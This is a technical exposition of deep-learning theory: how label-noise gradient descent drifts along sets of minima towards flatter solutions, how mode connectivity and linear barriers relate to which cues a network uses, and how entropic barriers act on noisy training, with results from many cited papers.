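*How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that label noise can make a network learn a useful signal instead of memorizing noise. Each input has two patches, one with a weak signal that determines the label and one with random noise that the network can memorize example by example. Ordinary gradient descent fits the training set but has a test error of at least 24%. Randomly flipping a small fraction of the labels at each step stops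 the memorization from growing, which lets signal learning catch up, and the test error becomes very small in high dimensions. But the training loss never gets close to zero, so the network doesn't reach the set of minima and the drift theorems don't apply.

### Sparse regression

For some models, drift provably leads to the same function from almost any starting point. Li and colleagues prove this for a regression problem with d input features, of which only κ matter. The labels are y = z·w*, where z is the input and w* has κ non-zero entries. The model is

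f = z·(u² − v²),

where u and v are now lists of d numbers, squared entry by entry. The difference w = u² − v² acts as the weight vector. With far fewer examples than features, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data.

When the inputs are random signs, the sharpness at a perfect fit is 4 times the sum of all uⱼ² + vⱼ². The flattest way to produce a given weight wⱼ is to set either uⱼ or vⱼ to zero, which makes uⱼ² + vⱼ² equal to |wⱼ|. So minimizing sharpness also minimizes the sum of the absolute weights, the ℓ1 norm. This is a standard way to find sparse solutions, and with enough random examples it recovers w* exactly.

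The ellipse is a very small model related to this one, with one example whose features are 2 and 1. Its penalty is a weighted ℓ1 norm, and the weighting makes the penalty smaller when the model fits the example with the weak feature. In the regression problem, the features have equal or nearly equal strength, and there are enough examples to tell them apart. Drift recovers the ground truth there because the ground truth is sparse.

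Li and colleagues leave out points where a parameter is exactly zero, which splits the set of minima into up to 2^(2d) pieces according to the signs of the 2d parameters. Flipping the sign of a parameter turns one piece into another and leaves every square unchanged, so all the pieces contain the same functions.

Within a piece, we can use the squares p = u² and q = v² as coordinates. The condition for a perfect fit is then a set of linear equations in positive numbers, so the piece becomes a convex region, and sharpness is a linear function on it. From any point that isn't the flattest, sharpness therefore decreases along some straight line within the region.

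The proof is difficult at the edges, where some parameters reach zero. The motion can stall there at points that aren't the flattest, just as a run on the ellipse with v exactly zero would stay at the strong cue forever. Li and colleagues rule this out with a quantity that increases along the path near such a point but equals minus infinity at the point. On the ellipse, ln v is such a quantity.

They prove that, for a small enough step size, label noise recovers w* to any desired accuracy from on the order of κ ln d examples. This holds with high probability over the training data, from any starting point outside a negligible set. Gradient descent without noise needs on the order of d examples if it starts from very large parameters, where the model behaves like its linear approximation. Its expected error with n examples is then at least (1 − n/d)‖w*‖². For κ = 50 and d = 10,000, κ ln d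 is about 460. With 1,000 examples, the noiseless method's expected error would still be at least 90% of the error from always predicting zero. In experiments of this size, *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* reports that SGD and Adam, both with label noise, reach a low test loss from fewer than 1,000 examples.

Several other papers support this result. *Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Lee and colleagues, 2020) had already proved recovery from arbitrary starting points for a narrower model, using on the order of κ² examples and a step size that changed in three phases. It also showed that Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions leads to dense solutions instead. *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation* (Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion, 2022) proved for a continuous-time version that label noise solves a least-squares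 problem with an ℓ1 penalty. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues) analysed linear networks with two trainable layers, whose weights first shrink and then align with the true solution.

The sparse answer depends on measuring sharpness by the trace. A rough calculation in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) shows that minimizing the largest curvature instead would minimize the largest weight, which favours spreading the weight over many features.

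### One feature copied across all neurons

*Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* proves a similar result for a nonlinear network. The output is the sum of m neurons,

f(x) = Σⱼ φ(θⱼ·x),

where each neuron has its own weight vector θⱼ and all weights in the second layer are fixed at one. The training inputs must be linearly independent, so there can't be more examples than input dimensions. The activation function φ must have positive first and third derivatives and satisfy a further technical condition, which φ(z) = z³ + z does.

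At a perfect fit, the sharpness is proportional to the sum of φ′(θⱼ·xᵢ)² over all neurons j and examples i. For each example, the neurons' outputs must add up to the label, and the sharpness is lowest when they are equal. Suppose two neurons with φ(z) = z³ + z have to produce a label of 4. If each contributes 2, the sum of squares is 32. If one contributes all 4, the sum is about 46.

The even division is also the only place where drift can stop. Where sharpness has no slope along the set of minima, φ″(θⱼ·xᵢ) must be the same for every neuron j. Since φ″ is strictly increasing, θⱼ·xᵢ is the same too. All neurons then respond identically to each training input, so the network has one linear feature copied m times.

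The paper uses local geodesic convexity to show that a run reaches a stopping point quickly and stays close once it is near, neither of which is guaranteed by having only one kind of stopping point. A geodesic is a path within the set of minima that gives the shortest route between nearby points on the path. The paper proves that wherever the slope of sharpness is small enough, sharpness doesn't curve downwards along any geodesic.

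The drift has two phases. While the slope is above the threshold, sharpness falls at some minimum rate, and this phase has to end because sharpness can't go below zero. Once the slope is below the threshold, convexity makes it shrink exponentially. A final lemma shows that when the slope is small, the neurons are close to the even division. Training with label noise of variance σ² therefore gets within ε of the flattest solution in about log(1/ε)/(η²σ²) steps, up to smaller factors.

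The result determines the network's responses only to the training inputs and their linear combinations. According to the conference version, training changes each θⱼ only in directions spanned by the training inputs. It leaves any other component of a neuron's initial weights unchanged, so the neurons' weight vectors become identical only if they start without such components, for example at zero.

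Suppose two cues always occur together, with their input coordinates in the ratio 2 to 1 throughout training. The direction that separates them is perpendicular to every training input, so training never changes the weights in that direction. Drift evens out the neurons' contributions but can't move the network from one cue to the other. Drift could do this on the ellipse because each cue had its own squared parameter.

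The paper also reports experiments with more examples than dimensions, a case its theorem doesn't cover. In those experiments, the neurons formed several clusters instead of collapsing into one.

### Why the starting point stops mattering

These theorems rely on two properties. First, sharpness has no bad local minimum within a piece of the set of minima, so drift can't get stuck on the way to the flattest solution. Second, all pieces contain the same functions, so it doesn't matter which one training reaches. For the nonlinear network, the set has only one piece, because it becomes a flat space when the contributions φ(θⱼ·xᵢ) are used as coordinates.

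Both theorems need the network's special form to establish these properties. Without the first property, which cue the network relies on can depend on where it lands, as it does for Adam on the ellipse. Without the second, networks at the flattest points of different pieces can rely on different cues, and the initial descent determines which cue the network uses.

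## Do networks that use different cues lie in disconnected sets?

Networks that use different cues can lie in disconnected sets, and a proof exists for one kind of small network. In experiments on real data, however, researchers who looked for a curved low-loss path between such networks have found one. When they call solutions disconnected, they usually mean that the straight line between two networks crosses high loss, which can happen even when a curved low-loss path connects them.

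### Copies of the same function

Many gaps in the set of minima separate networks that compute the same function and so use the same cues. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. A layer of 10 neurons has 3,628,800 orderings, and each is normally a different point in parameter space. With some activation functions, flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the outputs unchanged. The two valley floors of uv = 1 are copies of this kind, because (u, v) and (−u, −v) give the same output.

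Gaps between copies are harmless. A network that jumped across one would respond to exactly the same cues as before.

Other symmetries are continuous and produce long connected stretches of equal loss. In a network with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 3 and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 leaves the outputs unchanged. The same is true for every factor between 1 and 3, so a path of constant loss connects the original network to the rescaled one.

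*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) uses symmetries to count the connected components of the set of minima for some simple networks. Take a linear network with l layers, where every weight matrix is square and the data matrices X and Y are square and invertible. A perfect fit requires the product of the weight matrices to equal YX⁻¹. One can choose any invertible matrices for l − 1 of the layers, and these determine the last matrix. Invertible matrices form two connected components, one with positive determinants and the other with negative. The set of minima therefore has 2^(l−1) components, however wide the network is.

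The networks in all of these components compute the same function. With two layers and one neuron, the components are the two valleys of uv = 1. With two or more neurons per layer, swapping two neurons reverses the sign of a determinant, so reordering neurons alone can move any solution into any other component.

As the points (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) showed, the straight line between two copies on the same valley floor can cross high loss. Zhao and colleagues prove that for networks of any depth with a rescaling symmetry in the last two layers, the linear barrier between two points of the same component can be arbitrarily high. Under an additional assumption, this remains true even after the best possible reordering of the neurons in the last hidden layer. The extreme cases need very large weights, which ordinary training may never reach. Still, a high linear barrier alone doesn't prove that two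 networks lie in disconnected sets of minima or that they behave differently.

### How spare neurons join two cues

It is easy to build an example in which solutions that use different cues are disconnected. A unit with one parameter w passes on cue 1 with strength w when w is positive, and cue 2 with strength −w when w is negative. In the only training example, both cues and the label equal 1.

The unit fits perfectly at w = 1, using cue 1, and at w = −1, using cue 2. Any path between these points passes through w = 0, where the output is 0 and the loss is ½. The two solutions aren't copies of each other, since their outputs differ whenever the cues differ.

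If we add a second unit of the same kind and sum the outputs, the perfect fits satisfy |w₁| + |w₂| = 1, a connected diamond that contains both families. We can move from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which transfers the use of cue 1 from the first unit to the second, and then to (−1, 0), which gradually replaces cue 1 with cue 2. The loss stays at zero throughout. The two families still give different outputs on an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, where the output stays at 1 during the first move and falls steadily to −1 during the second.

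Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, prove a general result based on the same idea. They call a network dropout-stable if one can delete at least half the neurons in each layer and rescale the rest without raising the loss by more than a small amount ε. A path connects any two such networks, and the loss along it is never more than ε above the loss of the worse endpoint.

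For networks with one hidden layer, suppose A classifies by colour and B by shape. The path from A to B goes roughly as follows:

1. Lower the outgoing weights of A's dispensable neurons to zero and rescale the others. The loss is convex in the outgoing weights, so it can't rise above both its starting value and its final value on the way.
2. Give these idle neurons the incoming weights of B's essential neurons. Idle neurons don't affect the output, so the loss stays constant.
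3. Shift the outgoing weights from A's neurons to B's. At a fraction t of the way, the output is (1 − t) times A's output plus t times B's. Both networks fit the data, so the mixture does too.
4. Put the neurons in B's order, using the idle ones as temporary storage, and restore B's dispensable neurons.

The construction does not depend on which cues the networks use, so it can join a colour network to a shape network just as it joins two colour networks. The network's predictions on images with conflicting cues change from A's to B's in step 3.

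Kuditipudi and colleagues tested a related construction on VGG-11 image classifiers trained with dropout on CIFAR-10. On the straight line between two trained networks, the loss reached 2.34 and accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance for ten classes. On the constructed path, the loss stayed fairly low.

Other theorems assume width instead of dropout stability. Zhao and colleagues list one for networks whose layers don't get wider with depth. It requires more neurons in the first hidden layer than there are training examples, which means at least 50,001 for CIFAR-10. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove connectivity for wide two-layer ReLU networks even when the whole path must stay within the limit a particular optimizer puts on weight size. For the optimizer Muon, a width of 4P is enough, where P is the number of different on-off patterns a neuron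 can have across the training examples.

A theorem that a loss has no spurious valleys is weaker than a theorem that its minima are connected. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines a spurious valley as a connected part of the region below some loss level that contains no global minimum. The map with two valleys has no spurious valleys, because each valley contains perfect fits, but its set of minima has two components.

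### A proved gap between two cues

Kuditipudi and colleagues also prove that having many more neurons than the task requires doesn't guarantee that the solutions are connected. For every width h, they construct a data set that a network with two hidden neurons can fit perfectly, but for which the set of perfect solutions of a ReLU network with h hidden neurons is disconnected.

The inputs contain two groups of features, and each group alone determines the label. The first group has two features, f₁ and f₂, and the label equals ReLU(f₁) − ReLU(f₂). A network can use them with two neurons, one with a positive output weight and one with a negative one. The second group has h features, whose ReLU values add up to the label. A network can use these with one neuron per feature, all with positive output weights.

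The network that uses the second group has no spare neurons. On any path from it to the other network, some output weight would have to reach zero before becoming negative. At that point, at most h − 1 neurons would have to fit the data with positive weights, which a lemma shows is impossible. The argument also implies that a perfect fit with only positive output weights can't use f₁ or f₂. Every network in this component therefore relies on the second group, and none can reach the network that uses the other cue without leaving the set of perfect fits.

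This seems to contradict the proposition in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* that a low-loss path always joins two solutions with different mechanisms, "given sufficient overparameterization". The proof relies on a lemma in which one neuron per layer beyond the minimum is enough. For ReLU networks, one extra neuron can't always be enough, because the counterexample can have any width h.

The lemma assumes smooth activation functions, which *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* treats as a technical convenience. Zhao and colleagues describe the result behind the lemma more narrowly, saying that an extra neuron per layer connects copies of a minimal network that differ in the order of their neurons. Networks that use different cues aren't such copies. The theorems that require more neurons than training examples don't conflict with the counterexample, because the counterexample's data set always has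 more examples than the network has hidden neurons.

Zhang and colleagues prove another gap, in a narrow two-layer ReLU network. On their example, Muon and AdamW (a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights at each step) converge to different components of the zero-loss set, and the loss rises along every path between them. We can't tell from either construction how often training on ordinary data ends at an isolated solution like this.

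### Image classifiers with an added cue

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* studies this question using images with an artificial cue. In one data set, each CIFAR-10 image contains a box of 3 × 3 pixels, and the position of the box indicates the class. In a version of CIFAR-100, the colour of the box gives the first digit of the class number and its position gives the second. A third data set, Dominoes, joins each CIFAR-10 image to a Fashion-MNIST picture of clothing, and the kind of clothing always matches the class.

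The networks were ResNet-18 and VGG-13, trained for 100 epochs with SGD. Networks trained on images with the cue relied on it, while those trained on the original images did not. Both kinds performed well on images with the cue, so they are two low-loss solutions for the same data. Tests showed which cue a network used by removing the cue, randomizing it, or keeping it and replacing the underlying image.

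Straight lines between the two kinds of network crossed a barrier, and reordering the neurons to match their activations didn't remove it. Quadratic curves did much better. They have the form

θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two trained networks. To find the curve, one trains the middle point θ₁₂ to give a low loss at random positions t. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with boxes, it was easy to find curves that kept accuracy high between the two networks.

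When the box was placed at random, accuracy varied along these curves. Some change was unavoidable because the two endpoints give different answers when the box and the object indicate different classes. The experiment shows that the network can make this change without losing accuracy on the data used to find the curve.

Fine-tuning provided another test of what a linear barrier means. In one experiment, a ResNet-18 first learned CIFAR-10 with boxes in 70% of the images and then trained on 2,500 images without boxes. Besides ordinary fine-tuning, the paper tries a method with two extra terms in the loss. The barrier term raises the loss on the straight line back to the old network, while the invariance term makes the average internal response to each class the same with and without the box. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

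| Fine-tuning method | No box | Box present | Box in random place | Object replaced, box kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium step size | 75.8 | 98.6 | 27.7 | 78.6 |
| Both extra terms | 73.2 | 69.2 | 72.3 | 8.6 |
| Barrier term only | 72.9 | 65.2 | 71.3 | 8.3 |
| Invariance term only | 75.9 | 90.0 | 72.1 | 18.6 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network still gave the class indicated by the box 78.6% of the time when the object no longer matched it. Accuracy on images without boxes didn't reveal this. Each extra term alone removed most of the reliance on the box, so a network can change its cue by moving to a point separated from its old solution by a barrier.

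The barrier doesn't determine which new rule the network learns, though. On Dominoes with the same proportion of cues, the barrier term alone gave 74.6% accuracy without the clothing cue but only 28.2% with it, because the network had learned to use the clothing in the wrong direction.

Based on such results, *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* conjectures that if no straight low-loss line joins two networks, even after allowing for symmetries, they must rely on different mechanisms. It proves this for a simplified network with one hidden layer. The converse is false in general. In the two-parameter model with a + b = 1, a straight line at zero loss joins the colour solution to the shape solution, so the absence of a barrier can't show that two networks use the same cue.

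### BERT models that differ only in their seed

The image experiments steered networks towards different cues by changing the training data. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found linear barriers between models that had the same data and the same pretrained starting point. They studied BERT, an early language model, after fine-tuning on three tasks:

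- **MNLI**, 100 models: decide whether one sentence follows from another.
- **QQP**, 100 models: decide whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates.
- **CoLA**, 48 models: decide whether a sentence is acceptable English.

For MNLI and QQP, the random seed set the order of the training data and the initial weights of the final classification layer. For CoLA it set only the data order.

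A model can do well on MNLI with shortcuts. "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat", and a model that only checks for shared words may label both as implied. Another shortcut, based on syntax, is to treat any complete clause in the first sentence as implied by it. A model using this shortcut would wrongly conclude that "If the dog barked, the cat ran" implies "The dog barked". HANS is a diagnostic set of sentence pairs on which such shortcuts fail.

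**The convexity gap.** To compare two models, Juneja and colleagues start from the usual barrier height, the most by which the loss on the straight line exceeds the weighted average of the losses at its ends:

BH(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of [L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂)].

The convexity gap is the largest barrier height on any part of that line. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points are 0.5, 0.3, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.5. The barrier height between the ends is 0, since the loss never rises above 0.5. The convexity gap is 0.15, the height of the bump between the two dips.

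They evaluated eleven evenly spaced models on each line, using the same 512 random examples for every model. They used validation data for the main results, but convexity gaps in the training loss were also strongly related to performance on HANS.

**Clusters and strategies.** They then grouped the models with spectral clustering, which puts models with small gaps between them into the same cluster. Each task gave a larger and a smaller cluster:

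| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI validation, accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| HANS word-overlap pairs, accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP validation, F1 score | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| PAWS-QQP (reordered questions), F1 score | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, same sources as training, correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA, other sources, correlation | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The smaller MNLI cluster has 12 models, which treat sentences much like unordered bags of words. Models in the larger cluster are sensitive to syntax but tend to rely on the syntactic shortcut. Even on the word-overlap pairs, they averaged only 30.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The split is therefore between two imperfect strategies, rather than between a proxy and the intended rule.

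The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. On QQP the clusters differ only slightly on the diagnostic set, and ordinary validation performance tracks the convexity gaps better than diagnostic performance does. On CoLA the smaller cluster contains only one model.

An algorithm that matches neurons within each attention head found them already aligned across runs, so these networks aren't merely reordered copies of each other.

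Flatter models didn't reliably have the better strategy. The sharpness measure was the largest relative rise in loss within a tiny box around the parameters, and it predicted HANS performance poorly. A model's position relative to the two clusters predicted performance much better, with a correlation of −0.65 even when the convexity gaps came from only 256 examples. Drift under label noise lowers a different quantity, the trace of the Hessian, which this result doesn't directly test.

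Distance in parameter space also separated the clusters and predicted behaviour. Juneja and colleagues considered whether the gaps might simply reflect distance. They found that gaps and distance were related differently within clusters than between them, but the division was not sharp.

On QQP, they repeated the clustering at three stages of fine-tuning. Some models near the edge of the smaller cluster moved towards the larger one, while models near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre. They conclude that the clusters can trap a training run. But fine-tuning on QQP lasted only three epochs, so they didn't test what much longer training would do.

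The clusters also depend on how fine-tuning begins. When Juneja and colleagues trained the classification layer alone before training the whole network, most of the clustering disappeared. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Its models showed no clear clusters on MNLI, even though the barriers between them were about as high as those between the BERT models.

**Curved paths between the clusters.** An appendix to the paper shows that the clusters aren't separated in the sense that matters for the drift theorems. Juneja and colleagues easily found paths made of several straight segments between word-overlap models and better ones. The path they plot took about 720 training steps to find. Loss on MNLI stayed nearly constant along it, while loss on the HANS word-overlap pairs peaked on the way. On the straight line between the models, MNLI loss peaked with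 no matching peak on HANS.

So the better models lie in the same low-loss region as many models that rely on shortcuts. The paper calls its clusters basins, but it defines a basin by the loss along straight lines between models, not as the set of starting points that lead to one connected component.

### Newer tests on language models

Models that start from the same pretrained checkpoint are usually easier to join by a straight line than independently trained ones, according to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026). The BERT clusters are an exception. Straight lines typically fail to join independent runs unless one first reorders the neurons, as *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) explains, and for large data sets even reordering may not help. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reports no linear connectivity between transformers with fully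 separate initializations on WikiText-103, Enwik8 and One Billion Word, despite extensive searches over the order of attention heads.

Curved low-loss paths still connect some independently trained language models. Zhang and colleagues pretrained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with the optimizers AdamW and Muon. They found such paths between runs with the same optimizer and between runs with different ones, although loss rose substantially along the straight lines between runs.

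AdamW and Muon produce weight matrices with visibly different singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. The distribution of these values kept its shape along curves between runs with the same optimizer and changed gradually along curves between AdamW and Muon runs. This shows that a systematic difference between solutions can disappear along a low-loss path, but singular values don't show which cues a model uses.

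In a smaller test, on transformers that learned addition modulo 97, *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reports a path between two independent runs along which the loss stays below 0.0015 and accuracy stays above 99.85%. The paper conjectures that all parameters with a loss below 0.0015 form one connected region. This path is consistent with the conjecture, but it can't rule out other regions with loss this low that are disconnected from the one containing these two runs.

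Behaviour can also change where there is almost no barrier. In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), two fine-tuning runs of the same encoder disagreed on 8.3% of decisions, but the accuracy barrier on the straight line between them was 0.7 percentage points. The model halfway between them disagreed with one endpoint on 4.2% of decisions and with the other on 4.7%.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) covers the opposite case, where both endpoints behave the same way. In 33 pairs of model and language, it compares a state trained on correct answers with one distilled from a system prompt. At every midpoint between the two states, the rate of answers in the target language stayed above 0.87. Moving the same distance in a random direction didn't preserve the behaviour in any of the 33 cases.

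Large differences between seeds don't show what the geometry is either. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on facts about the positions of cities. The models' final losses were within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task with groups of cities from the same part of the world and tested it on groups that mixed the Americas with other regions. Test accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and for most models the pretraining seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed. These results are compatible with all three geometries: a connected set with falling sharpness, a connected set with a rise in sharpness, and a disconnected set.

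### What would establish a true gap

The barrier between two networks can't be higher than the highest loss on any path found between them. A failed search doesn't set a lower limit on the barrier, because the search may have missed a better path.

To prove a gap between the two families, one must find a set of parameters that every path between them crosses and on which the loss is always above some level. In the map with two valleys, the lines u = 0 and v = 0 form this set. In the example by Kuditipudi and colleagues, it consists of the points where one output weight is zero and none is negative.

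To stop drift from moving between the families, a barrier must separate every colour network from every shape network. If it separates only one colour network from one shape network, the colour network's connected set of minima might still contain other shape networks, perhaps copies of that shape network with its units reordered. Drift could then reach the shape family without crossing the barrier.

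Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss, which approaches zero as the outputs grow but never reaches it, so even a network that classifies everything correctly isn't at an exact minimum. We therefore have to choose a loss level and ask whether the region below it is connected. The answer can depend on the level. In the map with two valleys, the region with loss below 0.4 has two separate parts, which join when the level is raised to 0.6.

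Neither *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* nor Juneja and colleagues show that a wall of this kind exists in their trained networks. In these experiments, "disconnected" means that the loss rises along the straight line between two networks. The curved paths put the tested pairs in one of the two connected cases, at least at the loss levels measured. Which case applies depends on how sharpness varies between the networks, and a plot of the loss along the curve can't show that.

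## Where a low-loss path exists, does noise follow it?

Whether noisy training follows a low-loss path from a colour network to a shape network depends on how sharpness changes along the path. A rise in sharpness acts as an entropic barrier.

### The size of the push

In the valley model, with y measured along the floor and x across it, the loss is V = ½g(y)x², so the force along the floor is

−∂V/∂y = −½g′(y)x².

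If noise at temperature T shakes both coordinates equally and x settles much faster than y changes, x² averages T/g(y), and the average force is

−½g′(y) · T/g(y) = −d/dy [(T/2) ln g(y)].

So y moves as if it had a loss of its own, (T/2) ln g(y), which physicists call an effective potential.

Di Carlo and colleagues print T ln g(y) instead, because they drop the ½ when averaging over x. We can check the factor without using forces, since the long-run probability of a point is proportional to exp(−V/T). Integrating this over x gives √(2πT/g(y)), so the probability of being at y is proportional to g(y)^−½, which matches (T/2) ln g(y). Braun, in *Role of entropy barriers for diffusion in the periodic potential*, gets the same factor for a particle in a channel of varying width. Wei and Schwab (2019), in *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks*, also keep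 the ½. The missing ½ doesn't change the mechanism, but the barrier is half as high as the printed formula implies.

### Many steep directions

A real network has many steep directions, and their contributions add up to (T/2) Σᵢ ln gᵢ(y). Suppose there are 20 of them and each curvature triples between the end of a path and its middle. The barrier is then

(T/2) · 20 · ln 3 ≈ 11T.

In the long run, the network is about 59,000 (3¹⁰) times less likely to be at a given point in the middle than at a given point near the end. With a single steep direction, it would be only about 1.7 (√3) times less likely. The height of an entropic barrier therefore depends mostly on the number of directions that sharpen together.

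Lowering the noise doesn't change this ratio, because the entropic barrier shrinks in proportion to T. Lower noise only slows all motion along the floor in proportion. A barrier in the loss keeps its height when T falls, so crossing it becomes exponentially rarer.

Braun also calculates how much a series of narrow stretches slows diffusion along a channel under strong friction, which corresponds to plain gradient descent with noise. With one steep direction whose curvature varies a hundredfold, diffusion still runs at 66% of its free rate. Applying the same formula to 20 directions, each with curvature varying smoothly between 1 and 3, gives a slowdown of about 1,700 times. This is less than 59,000 because only a small part of the channel is as narrow as its narrowest point. The slowdown doesn't depend on T either.

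### Label noise stays on its own side

Under label noise, the drift theorem predicts that a network on a connected set stays on its side of any rise in sharpness. A model with two equally strong cues shows what this means for the choice of cue. Its output is

f = 2 tanh(u)·x₁ + 2 tanh(v)·x₂,

where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and +1. The only training example has x₁ = x₂ = 1 and label 1, so the minima form the connected curve tanh(u) + tanh(v) = ½. Let s = 2 tanh(u) be the share of the output that comes from cue 1. The sharpness is

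4(1 − s²/4)² + 4(1 − (1 − s)²/4)².

This is 6.25 when the network uses only one cue (s = 0 or s = 1) and rises to about 7.03 at s = ½. When the cues disagree, the output is 2s − 1 or its negative, which changes sign at s = ½, so the ridge lies exactly where the network switches from one cue to the other.

A run that lands at s = 0.52 drifts away from the ridge, towards cue 1. With label noise of ±0.5 and a step size of 0.01, the drift formula predicts that it will take about 32,500 steps to reach s = 0.70. A run that lands at 0.48 moves just as fast towards cue 2, so drift strengthens whichever cue was slightly ahead when the network first fitted the label.

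Li and colleagues prove a stronger version of the drift theorem, in which the whole path converges, not just its position at one chosen time. In the limit of small steps, this also rules out a run that crosses the ridge and comes back.

Under isotropic noise, the same ridge would be a barrier of only ½ ln(7.03/6.25), or about 0.06 in units of T, which would lower the probability at the top by about 6%.

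Whether there is a ridge can depend on the activation function. If two units with the same increasing activation function φ add up to a fixed output, their combined sharpness, as a function of one unit's share of that output, curves upwards where φ has a positive third derivative and downwards where it is negative. An even split is therefore the flattest solution in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, but here an even split between the two cues is the sharpest, because the third derivative of tanh is negative near zero.

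Ridges of high sharpness should be common wherever drift has finished. If two networks sit at separate strict local minima of sharpness on one connected set, sharpness has to rise along every path between them within the set. But a trained network may not have drifted far enough to reach such a minimum.

The ridge may also have no effect on drift under noise of another shape. Wei and Schwab show that noise can be chosen to lower other measures of curvature, provided they increase with each eigenvalue. To lower a measure F, the noise in steep direction i must have variance λᵢ·∂F/∂λᵢ, where λᵢ is the curvature in that direction. Damian and colleagues constructed a case where the network cycles endlessly, and Li and colleagues prove that such cycles are possible on a closed ring of minima. Any measure of sharpness that isn't constant along the cycle must rise somewhere on it.

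### Measurements on image classifiers

Noise moves real networks along low-loss paths. Wei and Schwab trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs. They took states from each run, continued training from them without noise until the training loss was about 0.005, and measured the loss along the straight lines between neighbouring results. After the first few epochs, the loss stayed close to zero along the whole chain, which had 2,700 points for one network and 4,020 for the other. Validation loss varied along the chains, so the networks' outputs on new images changed too. Each chain came from a single training run, so these results don't show that noise would move a network along a low-loss path to a separately trained one.

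Di Carlo and colleagues tested paths between separate networks. They trained copies of an image classifier, Wide ResNet-16-4, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs each, from different random seeds. To join two of them, they used AutoNEB, the path-finding method from *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018). AutoNEB places a chain of networks, called pivots, on the straight line between the endpoints. It then lowers the loss of each pivot in directions perpendicular to the path, and adds pivots wherever the loss between two neighbours is still too high.

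They measured curvature using the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, an estimate of its trace, and the leading part of its spectrum, estimated from 1,024 training examples. All three rose away from the endpoints. The loss fell between the first and second pivots, then stayed roughly constant while sharpness kept rising. The whole measured spectrum shifted upwards, which matters because a barrier against isotropic noise grows with the number of directions that sharpen.

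Part of this rise may come from how AutoNEB builds the path. Less noisy training tends to end at sharper points. Huang and Deng explain that full-batch gradient descent drives the largest curvature up to about 2/η, while minibatch noise typically holds it lower. Di Carlo and colleagues note that the coupling between pivots reduces the noise acting on them, but argue that the rise is real because it continues after the loss levels off, so lower loss alone doesn't explain it. Still, the pivots were optimized for only about 25 epochs, against 200 for the endpoints, so drift had less time to flatten them.

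**Networks released on the path.** To measure the push directly, Di Carlo and colleagues started networks at points on the path and trained them with SGD. After every 15 steps, they moved the networks back to the nearest point on the path. Moving them back after every step would remove the effect, because the push comes from fluctuations that build up over several steps. Without any correction, the networks moved off the path in other directions.

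The networks returned to the nearer end of the path, and those that started farther from it took longer. Smaller batches and larger step sizes sped up the return, even with time measured as the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Near the end of the path, the networks moved towards the flatter endpoint even though the loss rose in that direction. Adam and SGD with momentum produced a stronger effect than plain SGD.

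The valley model matches these directions, but it predicts a return time proportional to the batch size, whereas Di Carlo and colleagues found that an exponential curve fitted well. The slope in the loss may explain some of the difference, because it opposes the return and stays equally strong as the batch grows, while the push from the noise weakens.

They call the crossing "effectively forbidden", meaning extremely unlikely. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) similarly explains that, for methods that sample neural networks at random, solutions can be linked in theory but disconnected in practice if the sampler fails to cross the region between them. But the experiments on the path measured returns, so they don't provide a crossing rate. And since free networks leave the path, the results don't show that a free network would return to the same endpoint.

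In another experiment, Di Carlo and colleagues used ResNet-20 networks that shared their first k epochs of training and then continued separately with different data orders. They measured loss and curvature on the straight line between the finished networks. As k increased, the rise in loss along this line disappeared quickly, while the rise in curvature lasted to larger k. They saw the same pattern on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-20 and the deeper ResNet-110.

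They conclude that entropic forces matter relatively more late in training. They compare the ratio of the highest to the lowest loss on the line with the same ratio for the largest curvature, but these ratios don't measure forces on a common scale. To compare the barriers, we would need to estimate T, divide the rise in loss by it, and set the result against half the rise in Σ ln gᵢ.

### One path among many

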